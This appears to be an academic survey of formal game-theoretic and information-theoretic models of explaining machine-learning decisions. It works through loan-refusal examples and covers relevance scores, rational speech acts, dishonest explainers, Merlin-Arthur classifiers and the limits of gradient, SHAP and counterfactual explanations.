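Relevance is the expected utility of Alice's best action, calculated using the beliefs the explanation gave her. An explanation therefore scores higher on relevance if it makes her expect a better outcome, whether or not it improves her decision.

Before Bob says anything, Alice thinks race and wealth equally likely, so suing is worth $0.5\times(-1)+0.5\times5=2$ and she would sue. If Bob says "race", the value of her best action rises from 2 to 4.4, but she still sues. If he says "wealth", she doesn't sue, because she now thinks the probability of race is below one in six, the level above which suing is worthwhile.

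One could instead score an explanation by how much she gains, according to her new beliefs, from changing her mind. "Race" would then score 0. "Wealth" would score 0.4, because it stops her from bringing a lawsuit from which she now expects to lose 0.4. This ranking is wrong, because the bank did discriminate and she should sue. Watson and Floridi's score correctly ranks "race" higher here, even though "race" did not lead her to a better decision than she would have made without it.

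Another of their examples shows the problem more plainly. Jones is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 1 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth −2 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If he thinks rain has a 50% chance, he should take the umbrella, with an expected utility of 0. He then reads a forecast that puts the chance at 10%. Taking the umbrella is now worth −0.8 and leaving it −0.2, so he should leave it. The forecast has helped him, but the value of his best action has fallen from 0 to −0.2, so if the game scored forecasts, it would score this one lower than no forecast.

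The same feature can favour a false explanation. Suppose another bank lends to the wealthy and ignores race, but 95% of its applicants are either wealthy and white or poor and black. The explanation "The bank lends only to white people" matches its decisions for 95% of applicants. If this explanation made Alice 90% sure race was the reason, it would again score 4.4 for relevance, and she would sue and lose. The true explanation has no errors but scores 0 for relevance. Neither explanation dominates the other, so both are on the frontier, and the rules allow Alice to choose the false one.

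A careful Alice would notice that wealth and race go together among the bank's applicants and would not become 90% sure. Watson and Floridi say that she will tend to choose well if her probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that things she thinks 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. But this is an extra assumption, because someone can follow the rules of probability exactly and still start from bad beliefs. Scoring her choice by its actual outcome would remove the reward for wrongly expecting a good one.

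### Are the players too idealized?

The game may demand too much of Alice. Few refused applicants could write down their utilities and a prior, and one who could might not need Bob. Watson and Floridi reply that idealizations have been useful in many sciences, and that people who ask for explanations often have a choice to make and a suspicion to test. An applicant may ask because she suspects racism and is wondering whether to complain. She can start with rough inputs, see how much the results change when she varies them, and add hypotheses in later rounds.

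This is a reasonable defence of most of the inputs, but not of Watson and Floridi's suggestion that utilities can come from a simple ranking of outcomes. Alice likes winning a lawsuit best, not suing second, and losing least. The utilities 5, 0 and −1 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 0 and −5. With the first set, she should sue if the probability of race is above one in six, and with the second, only if it is above five in six. Bob therefore has to know how much worse losing would be for her than not suing.

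Their other reply is that "Alice" can be a team of people and machines. This makes the calculations easier but weakens the second score, because with a computer, Alice's $h$ can copy any $g$ exactly. Bob could then give her $f$ itself and score zero for both inaccuracy and complexity, even though the demand for simplicity should rule out $f$. The second score is meaningful only if $h$ is something a person can work out unaided.

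Watson and Floridi also consider an infinite regress. Alice and Bob together turn inputs into predictions, so a second Alice could ask a second Bob to explain how the pair does this, and so on. They answer that each game ends when its Alice has what she needs. They compare a chain of such games to the game of telephone, in which a message gets less accurate with each player. If each team disagreed with the previous one on up to 12% of cases, the third could disagree with the original model on as many as 36%.

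### Does anything go?

Although simplicity and relevance depend on Alice, Watson and Floridi extend their point about simplicity to all three scores, arguing that each is a matter of fact once the players have fixed the inputs. They "emphatically reject" the charge that the game makes any explanation as good as any other.

Changing the inputs can reverse a ranking, however. Suppose Alice has no interest in suing and is deciding whether to save up and apply again. Saving is worth 3 if wealth was the reason and −1 if race was, and not saving is worth 0. After "wealth", saving is worth $0.9\times3+0.1\times(-1)=2.6$. After "race", saving is worth −0.6, so she does better not to save, which is worth 0. "Wealth" is now the more relevant explanation, and it is good advice because the bank would accept her if she became wealthy.

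The bank's rule and both error rates are the same as before and only Alice's decision has changed, so this isn't relativism. But it does give power to whoever writes the list of choices. A bank that designed its own explanation software could include "save and reapply" and leave out "sue".

Fixed inputs give explanations three orderings, one for each score, rather than the unique ordering Watson and Floridi claim. Two explanations on the frontier have no overall ranking unless someone decides how much inaccuracy to accept for a given gain in simplicity or relevance.

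### Watson's later work

*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) gives a working method for making explanations relevant. SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average prediction, which may not be the difference an applicant is asking about. Watson's method replaces the average with a comparison group, such as successful applicants of the same sex. It tries several groups and keeps the one whose explanation gives the person asking the highest expected utility.

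Watson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), illustrates this with Ruth, an invented applicant to a model trained on German credit data. The model gives her a 0.73 chance of success, just below the 0.74 she needs, but the average is 0.70. Ordinary SHAP would therefore explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she failed. Compared with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics, Ruth asked for a long loan term, about twice the average. On the log-odds scale, the term contributed −0.115 to her prediction. Removing that contribution would raise her score to about 0.75, although she would have to run the model with a shorter term to be sure.

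Ruth's age, 26, contributed −0.168, more than the term did. Watson doesn't discuss this, and her only choices are to save more, borrow less or repay sooner. If she had also been considering a complaint about age discrimination, her age would have been the most relevant part of the explanation. Someone has to think of that choice before the method can take it into account.

In another example, two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical data and the same high predicted risk from diabetes. Bert would hate to give up bread and pasta, and Ernie would hate to give up meat. The method compares each patient with a different group, so Bert's explanation gives most weight to his body mass index and Ernie's to his blood pressure. Watson uses such cases to defend a position between objectivism, the view that the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on context, and relativism, the view that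 all explanations are equally good. Bert's and Ernie's explanations can both be accurate because they answer different contrastive questions. The patients could still be misled if nobody told them which group each explanation used, because the model treats them identically.

The method keeps the game's definition of relevance, so it still rewards explanations that make the user more hopeful. Watson imagines a 21-year-old black defendant who is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, with the same utilities as Alice. Ordinary SHAP and the new method both favour suing. Watson prefers the new explanation because it makes the defendant more confident that COMPAS is biased, which raises the expected utility of suing. That extra confidence may be misplaced. Watson calculated the explanations for a random forest that imitates COMPAS, and warns in the thesis that conclusions about the forest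 do not apply directly to COMPAS itself.

Watson's thesis gives three answers to the related worry that people will search through comparison groups until they find an explanation they like. Sometimes no one fits the description of the group, so the search fails. If only a few people fit it, the results will be unstable, which a proper statistical test should reveal. And if people have to declare which group they used, others can object to it. These are sensible safeguards, but they don't stop someone from trying twenty large groups and reporting the most encouraging result, unless that person must also declare the nineteen they rejected.

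The thesis also says explainers must report how uncertain their explanations are, which the rules of the game don't require. Earlier, the two-input formula dominated the rule list with an inaccuracy of 0.08 against 0.09. If Bob had tested each on 100 applications, the difference would be one mistake, which could easily be due to chance.

Watson's biggest proposed change is to drop the assumption that Bob is on Alice's side. A bank that has refused her a loan has reasons to prefer "wealth" to "race" as the explanation, and it could steer her through Bob's choices of map, family and kernel. Watson conjectures, without proof, that a Bob with a large enough advantage in computing power could always make Alice believe an explanation that is worse than the best available. If so, better scoring rules would not be enough to protect her, and she would need access to the model or help from someone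 who has it.

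## What other formal models describe an explainer and an inquirer?

Watson and Floridi's relevance score depends on how good Alice's best choice looks to her after the explanation, so an explanation can score highly by giving her false hope. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, instead measure how much better she actually does because of the explanation. They treat explaining as a kind of conversation and adapt the rational speech act framework, a theory from linguistics in which speaker and listener each reason about what the other will do. The only rule they add for explanations is that "because X" is true only if X was among the actual causes of the fact in question.

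### How speaker and listener reason about each other

A man turns up late to meet two friends, and one of them, Charlie, is cross. The man knows his lateness is part of the reason. He also forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and he thinks there is an even chance that Charlie is cross about that too. When Charlie leaves the room, the man asks the other friend why Charlie is cross, so that he can decide whether to apologize for the lateness alone or for both. The right apology is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1. The friend knows the answer but has time to mention only one cause.

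Harding and colleagues analyse such exchanges in three steps. Let $s$ be a situation that the listener considers possible, $m$ a message, and $R(a,s)$ the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{literal listener:}&\quad P_0(s\mid m)\propto P(s)\times[\,m\text{ is true in }s\,]\\
\text{speaker:}&\quad \text{choose the } m \text{ with the highest } R(a_0(m),s)-\text{Cost}(m)\\
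\text{pragmatic listener:}&\quad P_1(s\mid m)\propto P(s)\times P(\text{speaker says }m\mid s)
\end{aligned}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the message is true and 0 if it is false. A literal listener rules out the situations in which the message is false, then takes the action $a_0(m)$ that now looks best. "Because you were late" is true whether or not Charlie minds about the birthday, so a literal listener learns nothing from it and might as well choose at random. If he hears "Because you forgot the birthday", he apologizes for both.

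The speaker knows the real situation and works out what a literal listener would do. If Charlie minds only the lateness, "late" earns the man 0 on average and "birthday" earns him −1, so she says "late". If Charlie minds both, "birthday" earns him 1, so she says that. The model can also account for the effort of producing and understanding a message, but here both messages take the same effort.

A pragmatic listener knows that the speaker chooses in this way. When he hears "because you were late", he infers that Charlie does not mind about the birthday, because otherwise his friend would have mentioned it. He makes the right apology and gets 1. The goodness of an explanation is the reward he actually gets after hearing it, minus the reward he would have got by acting on his prior beliefs:

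$$\text{Goodness}(m,s)=R(a_1(m),s)-R(a_{\text{prior}},s)$$

Here that is $1-0=1$, even though the explanation named only a cause he already knew about.

Someone refused a loan can reason the same way. If a lender she trusts tells her only that her income was too low, she will probably infer that nothing else important counted against her. The inference is sound if the lender is trying to help, but a dishonest lender can use it to mislead her with a true statement.

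### Why speakers prefer short answers

A thatched house has burned down during a drought, and a neighbour whose own roof is thatched asks why. The fire needed both the thatch and the drought. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because the roof was thatched and there was a drought" are equally useful to him, since either would lead him to replace his roof. The speaker will therefore give the shorter answer if the longer one takes even slightly more effort. Harding and colleagues don't need a separate rule that explanations must be minimal, because they derive this preference by assuming only that the speaker wants to help and that words take effort.

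The example explains less well why she should mention the thatch rather than the drought. The neighbour initially thinks it equally likely that such fires result from thatch alone, from drought alone, from either one, or only from both together. Keeping his roof is worth 1 if drought alone is the cause and −1 otherwise, while replacing it is worth 0. After "because of the drought", keeping the roof has an expected reward of −1/3, so a perfectly rational neighbour would replace it after either short answer, and the two are equally useful. "Thatch" is the more useful answer only if he sometimes makes mistakes. Harding and colleagues model these mistakes by making the probability of each action proportional to $e^{\beta\times\text{expected reward}}$, where a lower $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta=1$, he replaces the roof 73% of the time after "thatch" and 58% of the time after "drought".

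Longer answers are sometimes worth the extra length. Suppose a man comes home to find his milk gone and knows that one or both of his flatmates, Charlie and Dana, took it. He thinks the three possibilities are equally likely, but in fact both took it. Confronting the sole culprit is worth 1 to him, and so is confronting both if both are guilty. Confronting only an innocent flatmate is worth −1, and every other combination is worth 0. If he takes answers literally, "Charlie took it" gives him no reason to prefer confronting Charlie alone to confronting both, so he would get 0.5 on average. "Charlie and Dana took it" would get him 1. A third flatmate who knows the truth should therefore name both, unless the penalty for the extra length is more than 0.5.

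Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, make minimality part of the definition instead. On their account, a set of facts explains an event, relative to what the inquirer knows, if it meets four conditions:

1. The event happened in every situation the inquirer considers possible.
2. In each of those situations where the facts hold, they are a sufficient cause of the event.
3. No smaller part of the set meets condition 2.
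4. The inquirer does not already know whether the facts hold.

In their main example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. If either match alone would have burned it down, "the first arsonist did it" and "the second arsonist did it" are both explanations, but condition 3 excludes "they both did it". If the fire needed both matches, and the inquirer also considers causes such as lightning possible, only the two arsonists together explain it, because naming one would make the inquirer ask who the accomplice was.

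The stolen milk example resembles the case where either match was enough. "Charlie took it" therefore counts as an explanation under the definition, while "Charlie and Dana took it" does not, although the second answer is more useful to someone who wants the thefts to stop. Condition 4 also excludes "because you were late". Harding and colleagues give the better account of what people should say in both examples. Halpern and Pearl's definition has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of anyone's rewards or costs. Halpern and Pearl also offer separate measures of how probable and how powerful an explanation is, but admit that they have no way to settle conflicts between the two.

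The cost of a message affects what the speaker says but does not appear in the formula for goodness. Suppose both flatmates took it, but the cost of naming both is so high that the speaker names one at random. On hearing "Charlie took it", a pragmatic listener assigns probability 2/3 to Charlie having acted alone, confronts only Charlie, and gets 0. Without any answer he would have confronted both and got 1, so the short answer has a goodness of −1.

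Cost can therefore explain why people give short explanations, but it doesn't make those explanations better. Harding and colleagues also assume that listeners interpret every message correctly, however complicated it is. By their formula, Bob's printout of a hundred million parameters could be as good an explanation as one clear sentence. They suggest that a later version could allow for misunderstanding. A version for explanations of machine-learning models would have to include this change.

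### What if the speaker doesn't know the listener's plans?

A speaker who knew exactly what the listener was deciding could simply tell him what to do. Harding and colleagues point out that most people who ask why are not in that position, and that the speaker often has no particular decision in mind. For such cases they propose a stand-in called the manipulation game. The listener picks one variable $X$ to change. His reward is the probability, over all the background conditions that might have held, that some change to $X$ would alter whether the event happens:

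$$R(X)=\sum_{u}P(u)\times[\text{some change to }X\text{ would alter the event in }u]$$

Suppose that 60% of a lender's applicants have low incomes and 10% have missed payments, independently of each other. If the model refuses only people with both problems, changing the record of missed payments changes the decision for the 60% with low incomes, while changing income changes it for only the 10% with missed payments. A speaker should then blame the missed payments, the rarer problem. If either problem is enough for a refusal, changing the record of missed payments changes the decision only for the 40% with adequate incomes, while changing income changes it for the 90% with no missed payments. The speaker should then blame low income, the more common problem. Psychologists have found that people choose causes this way, citing abnormal ones when an event needs several causes together and normal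 ones when any one of them is enough.

The manipulation game measures usefulness across the whole population, without accounting for the listener's circumstances. If either problem is enough for a refusal and the applicant has both, a higher income alone would not get her the loan, even though income is the best answer by the game's measure. The measure is therefore better suited to a scientist looking for a generally effective intervention than to an applicant deciding what to do next.

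### The bank case with a different score

Watson and Floridi's bank shows how much the choice of score matters. Suing is again worth −1 to Alice if wealth was the reason for her refusal and 5 if race was, against 0 for not suing, and at even odds she would sue without any explanation. If she always takes the action with the highest expected reward, "race" leads her to sue and "wealth" leads her not to. The goodness scores are then:

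| Explanation | If race was the reason | If wealth was the reason | Watson and Floridi's relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Race" | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| "Wealth" | −5 | +1 | 0 |

Without an explanation, Alice would have sued. If race was the reason, she would have won, so the explanation "race" gains her nothing and "wealth" leaves her 5 worse off. If wealth was the reason, she would have lost 1, a loss that "wealth" prevents and "race" does not. Watson and Floridi's score for "race" is 4.4 in both cases.

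The goodness score no longer rewards false hope, but a true answer scores zero if it confirms what Alice already planned to do. Harding and colleagues can partly fix this by adding up rewards over several decisions. Suppose Alice is also deciding whether to save up and apply again, which is worth 3 if wealth was the reason and −1 if race was. If she thought the two reasons equally likely, she would save. If race was the reason, hearing "race" spares her that loss of 1, so the answer's total score rises from 0 to 1.

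Goodness also depends on the real situation, which Alice doesn't know, so she can't use it to choose between explanations, but an auditor with access to the bank's model could. Alice can calculate Watson and Floridi's score from her own beliefs, though these may be wrong.

### When the explainer has something to hide

Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker wants to help. In *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) study an explainer who may prefer to hide a good explanation. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns €50,000 a year and tells her that she would have got it if she earned €100,000. That is true, but she would also have got it on her present salary if she had been a man. As in Watson and Floridi's example, the bank has used a true statement to hide discrimination.

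Asher and colleagues base the explanation the bank owes her on why she asked. The refusal surprised her, so her beliefs about the bank must have been incomplete or mistaken. Asher and colleagues call this gap her "conundrum". If she thought the bank looked only at salaries, she needs to know of a change to another factor that would have got her the loan. If she thought €50,000 was enough, she needs the correct figure. A fair and adequate explanation is a set of what-if statements that resolves her conundrum and exposes every prejudicial factor that affected her.

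They then model her search for this set as a game against the bank. The bank can see how the model behaves and she can't, but it has to report the model's outputs truthfully. She can always get the whole set eventually. How long it takes depends on what the rules allow her to ask:

| What she may do | Difficulty of finding the explanation |
|---|---|
| Ask only for another what-if statement, which the bank chooses | Exponential in the worst case |
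| Also ask about a particular change | PLS-complete |
| Also challenge the bank with a claim it must correct or complete | Linear in the number of statements she needs |

If the bank chooses what to reveal, it can save the statements the applicant needs until last. Suppose the model uses forty yes-or-no facts, and changing more than three of them would describe a quite different applicant. There are $40+780+9{,}880=10{,}700$ ways to change three or fewer, and the bank could show her nearly all of them first. The total grows exponentially with the number of facts if the permitted number of changes rises in proportion to it.

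If the inquirer can ask about particular changes, she can direct the search. The problem is then among the hardest in a class called polynomial local search (PLS). Each step is quick, but no known method always finishes in polynomial time.

A challenge is much faster. If the applicant says, "My salary should have been enough," the bank must supply the missing information, for instance that her salary would have been enough for a man. This works because the rules oblige the bank to answer a challenge helpfully. The result supports giving applicants a legal right to such answers, but it does not give them a way to get answers from a bank that has no such duty.

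Some models also make her task harder because their decisions keep reversing as more facts are added. In another example from Asher and colleagues, a salary of €100,000 would get someone the loan, but not if a court had also convicted them of fraud. They would still get it if another court had overturned the conviction and they had received a medal. Asher and colleagues call the number of reversals the "flip degree" and use it to measure how complex a full explanation must be. If the decision reverses once and then stays the same whatever else changes, a few statements can describe the model's behaviour around that applicant, but each further reversal may require another search.

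### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Another way to deal with an untrustworthy explainer is to add an opponent. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) borrows the idea from interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power checks the claims of a more powerful prover that it can't trust. In the paper's system, a program called Arthur classifies an image or a record from only a small part of it, such as a few pixels. A second program, Merlin, selects a part to lead Arthur to the right class, and a third, Morgana, selects one to lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of them sent the part and may answer "don't know".

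Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Suppose they have to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and both kinds show sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would classify every picture correctly, but the patches would explain nothing, because sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Morgana can fool Arthur by sending a patch of sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to stop relying on such patches, and Merlin has to send something that appears only in pictures of boats.

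The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. Precision is the probability that another picture containing the selected part belongs to the same class. Suppose that, in each class, Arthur fails to give the right answer on Merlin's selections at most a fraction $\varepsilon_c$ of the time, and that Morgana tricks Arthur into the wrong class at most a fraction $\varepsilon_s$ of the time. Then

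$$\text{precision}\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s/B}$$

where $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller and $\alpha$ measures how good Morgana is at finding parts that convince Arthur, compared with Merlin. The remaining term, $\kappa$, depends on how the parts are distributed in the data. If $\varepsilon_c=0.05$, $\varepsilon_s=0.02$ and the other three terms equal 1, the precision is at least 93%. If $\kappa$ is 10, the guarantee falls to 78%.

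Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate $\kappa$ with a set of fourteen pictures. In the first class, six pictures show a different fish each and a seventh shows six fruits. In the second, six pictures show one of those fruits each and a seventh shows all six fish. Merlin can send a fish to indicate the first class and a fruit to indicate the second. This works on twelve of the fourteen pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only on the two that show six objects. Yet each fish and each fruit appears exactly once in each class, so the precision is only 50%. Here $\kappa$ is 6. For realistic data $\kappa$ is hard to calculate, so the guarantee depends on assuming that it is small. In tests on handwritten digits, the measured precision always stayed above the bound calculated on that assumption, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

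Another experiment is relevant to dishonest lenders. The researchers trained the system on census records to accept only men, and allowed Merlin to send Arthur one fact about each person. They also penalized Merlin for revealing the person's sex. When Arthur did not have to resist Morgana, Merlin began sending education for men and working hours for women. Arthur still discriminated, but an inspector would have seen only innocent-looking facts. When the researchers required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to sending the person's sex. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance, so the discrimination stopped.

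The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. If these had been left in, Merlin could have used them to indicate a person's sex, much as a lender could use postcodes to indicate race. Morgana can stop Merlin from using a private code, but not from using a proxy that is informative. An auditor would still have to judge whether the facts Merlin sends are acceptable.

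The auditor also needs a Morgana as capable as the lender's Merlin. This is easy with few inputs, since the auditor could try all 3,432 ways to choose seven facts from fourteen. The main drawback is that the guarantee covers only classifiers trained in this way. The lender would have to replace its existing model $f$ with a new classifier, which might be harder to train or less accurate.

### Explanations as short messages

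Treviso and Martins (2020) study how much a short message can convey about a classifier's decision. Their paper shares the main title *The Explanation Game* with Watson and Floridi's. In their setup, a classifier labels a text, an explainer picks out some of the text's words, and a "layperson" who sees only those words tries to guess the label. The score is the proportion of guesses that match the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct.

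The layperson can be a human or a program. When it is a program, Treviso and Martins use a simple one, a linear formula that ignores word order, because a powerful program might guess correctly even from a bad explanation. Using a simple program avoids the difficulty in Watson and Floridi's game when Alice has a computer.

In tests on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, longer messages improved the layperson's guesses up to a point and then made them worse. With no message, the layperson learns nothing about the review. If the explainer sends the whole review, the layperson can't tell which words mattered to the classifier and has to classify the review alone. Simplicity therefore improved accuracy in this experiment, at least for a reader with limited abilities.

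Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer together with a program acting as layperson, which risks the kind of private code that Morgana prevents. They banned very common words from the messages and usually hid the classifier's label from the explainer during training. On film reviews, human readers given fewer than three words per review on average matched the classifier 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the best of the other methods applied to the same classifier. On the sentence pairs, the program trained with the explainer matched the classifier 94% of the time but humans did so only 58% of the time, which suggests that the two programs had developed a private code anyway.

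As with surrogates, matching the classifier's outputs doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Someone who sees "dull" and "tedious" will correctly guess that the classifier labeled a review negative, even if the classifier used neither word and relied on the director's name.

In a third paper called *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2020) describe a game whose players are the model's input features, rather than an explainer and an inquirer. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, divide the prediction among the features. Merrick and Taly show that small differences in how researchers set up this game can greatly change the shares, and that SHAP's version can give substantial credit to features the model doesn't use.

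### Where simplicity enters each model

*A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (Cope and McBurney, 2021) scores an explanation by how much it increases the inquirer's understanding, which is the product of several quantities. Simplicity enters through one of them, a compression factor. This is the length of the shortest possible description of what she knows about the subject (its Kolmogorov complexity) divided by the length of the description she actually stores. If she stores 41 bits of knowledge in 82 bits, the factor is 0.5. The factor measures how compactly she stores what she knows, not how short the explanation was. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the score is more useful as a definition than as a test.

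| Model | Role of simplicity |
|---|---|
| Watson and Floridi | A separate score, based on Alice's errors in predicting what the explanation implies |
| Halpern and Pearl | A condition that every explanation must meet |
| Harding and colleagues | A cost to the speaker, from which a preference for short answers results |
| Asher and colleagues | A limit on how far a what-if statement may depart from the inquirer's case |
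| Wäldchen and colleagues | A limit on how much Merlin may send |
| Treviso and Martins | A limit on the number of words, together with a reader of limited ability |
| Cope and McBurney | One factor in the score for understanding |

A model that favors simplicity by penalizing effort needs a weight to compare effort with reward, just as LIME's penalty needs one to compare complexity with error. Harding and colleagues don't say how to set this weight. Limiting the size of the explanation avoids the need for a weight, but somebody has to choose the limit, and a very tight one can do harm. When Wäldchen and colleagues allowed Merlin to send only a few pixels, Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits, and the guaranteed precision dropped sharply.

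Treviso and Martins varied the length limit and measured which length worked best, which is probably the most practical approach for a lender. The lender would have to test with real applicants, because on the sentence pairs, the explainer that did best with a program as its reader did worst with people of all the methods applied to the same classifier.

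## How much accuracy must be given up to make an explanation simple?

A lender can make its explanations simpler by shortening its description of the model $f$, which risks misdescribing $f$, or by replacing $f$ with a model simple enough to need no separate description, which risks predicting repayment less well. The evidence favors replacing $f$. On data like the lender's, a simple model often predicts about as well as a complicated one, while a short description of a complicated model can be free of errors and still reveal almost nothing about it.

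### Accurate explanations that rule nothing out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, judge an explanation by how far it narrows down what the model could be. The inquirer starts with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that $f$ might be, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. She knows the prediction for her own case, $x_0$, which leaves the functions that agree with $f$ there. The explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$ then leaves only those that would have received the same explanation:

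$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}&=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}\\ \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}&=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}\end{aligned}$$

The explanation is informative if the smaller set also has a lower Rademacher complexity, meaning that its functions are less able to match random labels on $n$ cases:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

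Suppose a refused applicant does not know how $f$ would treat her brother or her neighbour. All four combinations of decisions are possible, so the set of functions she considers possible can match any labels for the two people, and its complexity is 1. The lender then explains that $f$ refuses everyone with two missed payments, and her brother has two. Two combinations remain, and the complexity falls to 0.5.

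If the lender had said only "We refused you because the model's output was 'refuse'", all four combinations would remain. Günther and colleagues call this the tautological explanation. It depends on $f$, concerns her case and contains no errors, so by many published standards it is perfectly faithful. It is also very short, unlike Bob's printout of the network, which was accurate but far too long for Alice, but it tells the applicant only what she already knew.

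Some explanations exclude a few functions and are still uninformative. A gradient lists how fast the output changes with each input at $x_0$. A decision tree's output is constant except where the tree splits, so the gradient is zero for almost every applicant. If an applicant earns £30,000, a zero gradient excludes only the trees that split at exactly £30,000, and the remaining trees can match random labels as well as the full set could.

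### Straight lines and wiggly ones

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on income alone, and one applicant knows that the relationship is a straight line. Her score is 0.40 at £30,000, and the lender tells her that the score rises by 0.01 for each extra £1,000. Only one line fits both facts, so she can work out the score at any income, such as 0.55 at £45,000.

Now suppose she knows only that the score stays within 0.01 of some straight line. With $I$ for income in thousands of pounds, the model might be

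$$f(I)=0.40+0.01\,(I-30)+0.01\,\sin\big(10\,(I-30)\big)$$

The gradient at £30,000 is now $0.01+0.10=0.11$, eleven times the slope of the underlying line. If she uses it to predict her score at £45,000, she gets 2.05, which is impossible for a probability. The real score is within 0.01 of 0.55. With a minus sign in front of the sine, the gradient would be −0.09, and she would conclude that a pay rise would lower her score. In both cases, the gradient is the exact slope of $f$ at her income.

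Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is uninformative for every function of this wiggly kind. Any function in the set that matches the labels of a sample of other applicants can be bent within a tiny interval around her income until its gradient there agrees with that of $f$, without changing the score of anyone in the sample. Knowing the gradient therefore leaves the set as flexible as before, and so would knowing a thousand gradients at different points. The same argument covers the set of all differentiable functions, and a similar one covers polynomials of unlimited degree.

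### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP is uninformative if $f$ could be any decision tree, even though it averages the model's outputs over much of the data. The shares it assigns to features depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that match the applicant's in at least one feature. A deep enough tree can use branches so narrow that they avoid those inputs, and so give any scores to a sample of other applicants while keeping the averages fixed.

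The result also holds for some generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate function of each input. SHAP should do best on these models because it recovers each function's contribution to a prediction exactly. But if the functions can be arbitrarily deep trees, the correct contributions for one applicant give no information about an applicant with a different income.

An anchor is a rule such as "income under £35,000 and at least two missed payments", together with its precision, the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision as the applicant. A weak counterfactual gives some input with a different outcome, while a strong one gives the nearest such input and so implies that no smaller change would alter the decision.

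| Explanation | Uninformative if $f$ could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Gradients are limited in size and change slowly |
| SHAP | Any decision tree | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Any decision tree | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | $f$ is any decision tree |
| Weak counterfactual | Any decision tree or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth |
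| Strong counterfactual | | $f$ is any decision tree or any continuous function |

The methods that still work on complicated functions make a claim about a whole region of inputs. A counterfactual does this only if it is the nearest input with a different outcome, since every closer input must then have the same outcome as the original. Software for generating counterfactuals usually searches for a nearby input with a different outcome and can't guarantee that it has found the nearest, so in practice people learn only that one particular change would alter the outcome.

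"Uninformative" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. If an anchor has a precision of 99%, a person picked at random from those who fit the rule has a 99% chance of refusal, whatever kind of function $f$ is. The anchor counts as uninformative because, for any list of applicants drawn up beforehand, some deep tree gives them arbitrary decisions and keeps the 99%. The theorem shows that nobody can safely draw conclusions about particular people from the anchor, though the refusal rate for the group is still worth knowing. Similarly, an applicant told "You would have got the loan at £45,000" may learn nothing about the decision at £46,000, but the statement is a full answer for someone who has been offered a job at £45,000.

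Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision. They reply that the algorithms examine other inputs to produce their explanations, so a good explanation should reveal something about how $f$ behaves on those inputs. This is reasonable to expect of an algorithm that auditors will use thousands of times, but less reasonable to expect of a letter answering one applicant's question.

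### What restores the information

Knowing that $f$ is simple is one remedy. Another is to keep $f$ and add a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius $r$ and a rate $\delta$ such that, for any two inputs $x$ and $y$ within $r$ of $x_0$,

$$\lVert \mathcal{E}(f,x)-\mathcal{E}(f,y)\rVert\le\delta\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

Suppose the lender reports a gradient of 0.01 at £30,000 and guarantees that, within £5,000 of that income, the gradient changes by at most 0.001 for each £1,000. With the guarantee, the applicant can predict her score at other incomes in that range with a known margin of error. Her score would be 0.43 at £33,000, give or take 0.0045, and 0.45 at £35,000, give or take 0.0125. To give the guarantee honestly, the lender has to establish how $f$ behaves across the whole interval, which is more work than calculating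 one gradient.

These results show whether an explanation conveys any information but not how much, so they don't establish how much accuracy must be given up for simplicity. Any drop in complexity, however small, is enough for an explanation to count as informative. Gradients are informative under any finite limit on how fast they change, even one so loose that the explanation would be useless in practice. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring the amount of information to later work.

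They nevertheless doubt that current local explanations are fit for auditing or for high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer shows that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. An auditor who can run $f$ can instead check a surrogate against it on enough randomly chosen applications to bound how often the two disagree, without assuming that $f$ is smooth.

The theorems assume that the software calculates each explanation exactly, so approximation errors in practice can only make matters worse. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) separately find that two of the methods, SHAP-style local scores and LIME, can't reliably detect which features matter near an input, even when the calculations are exact and the features are independent.

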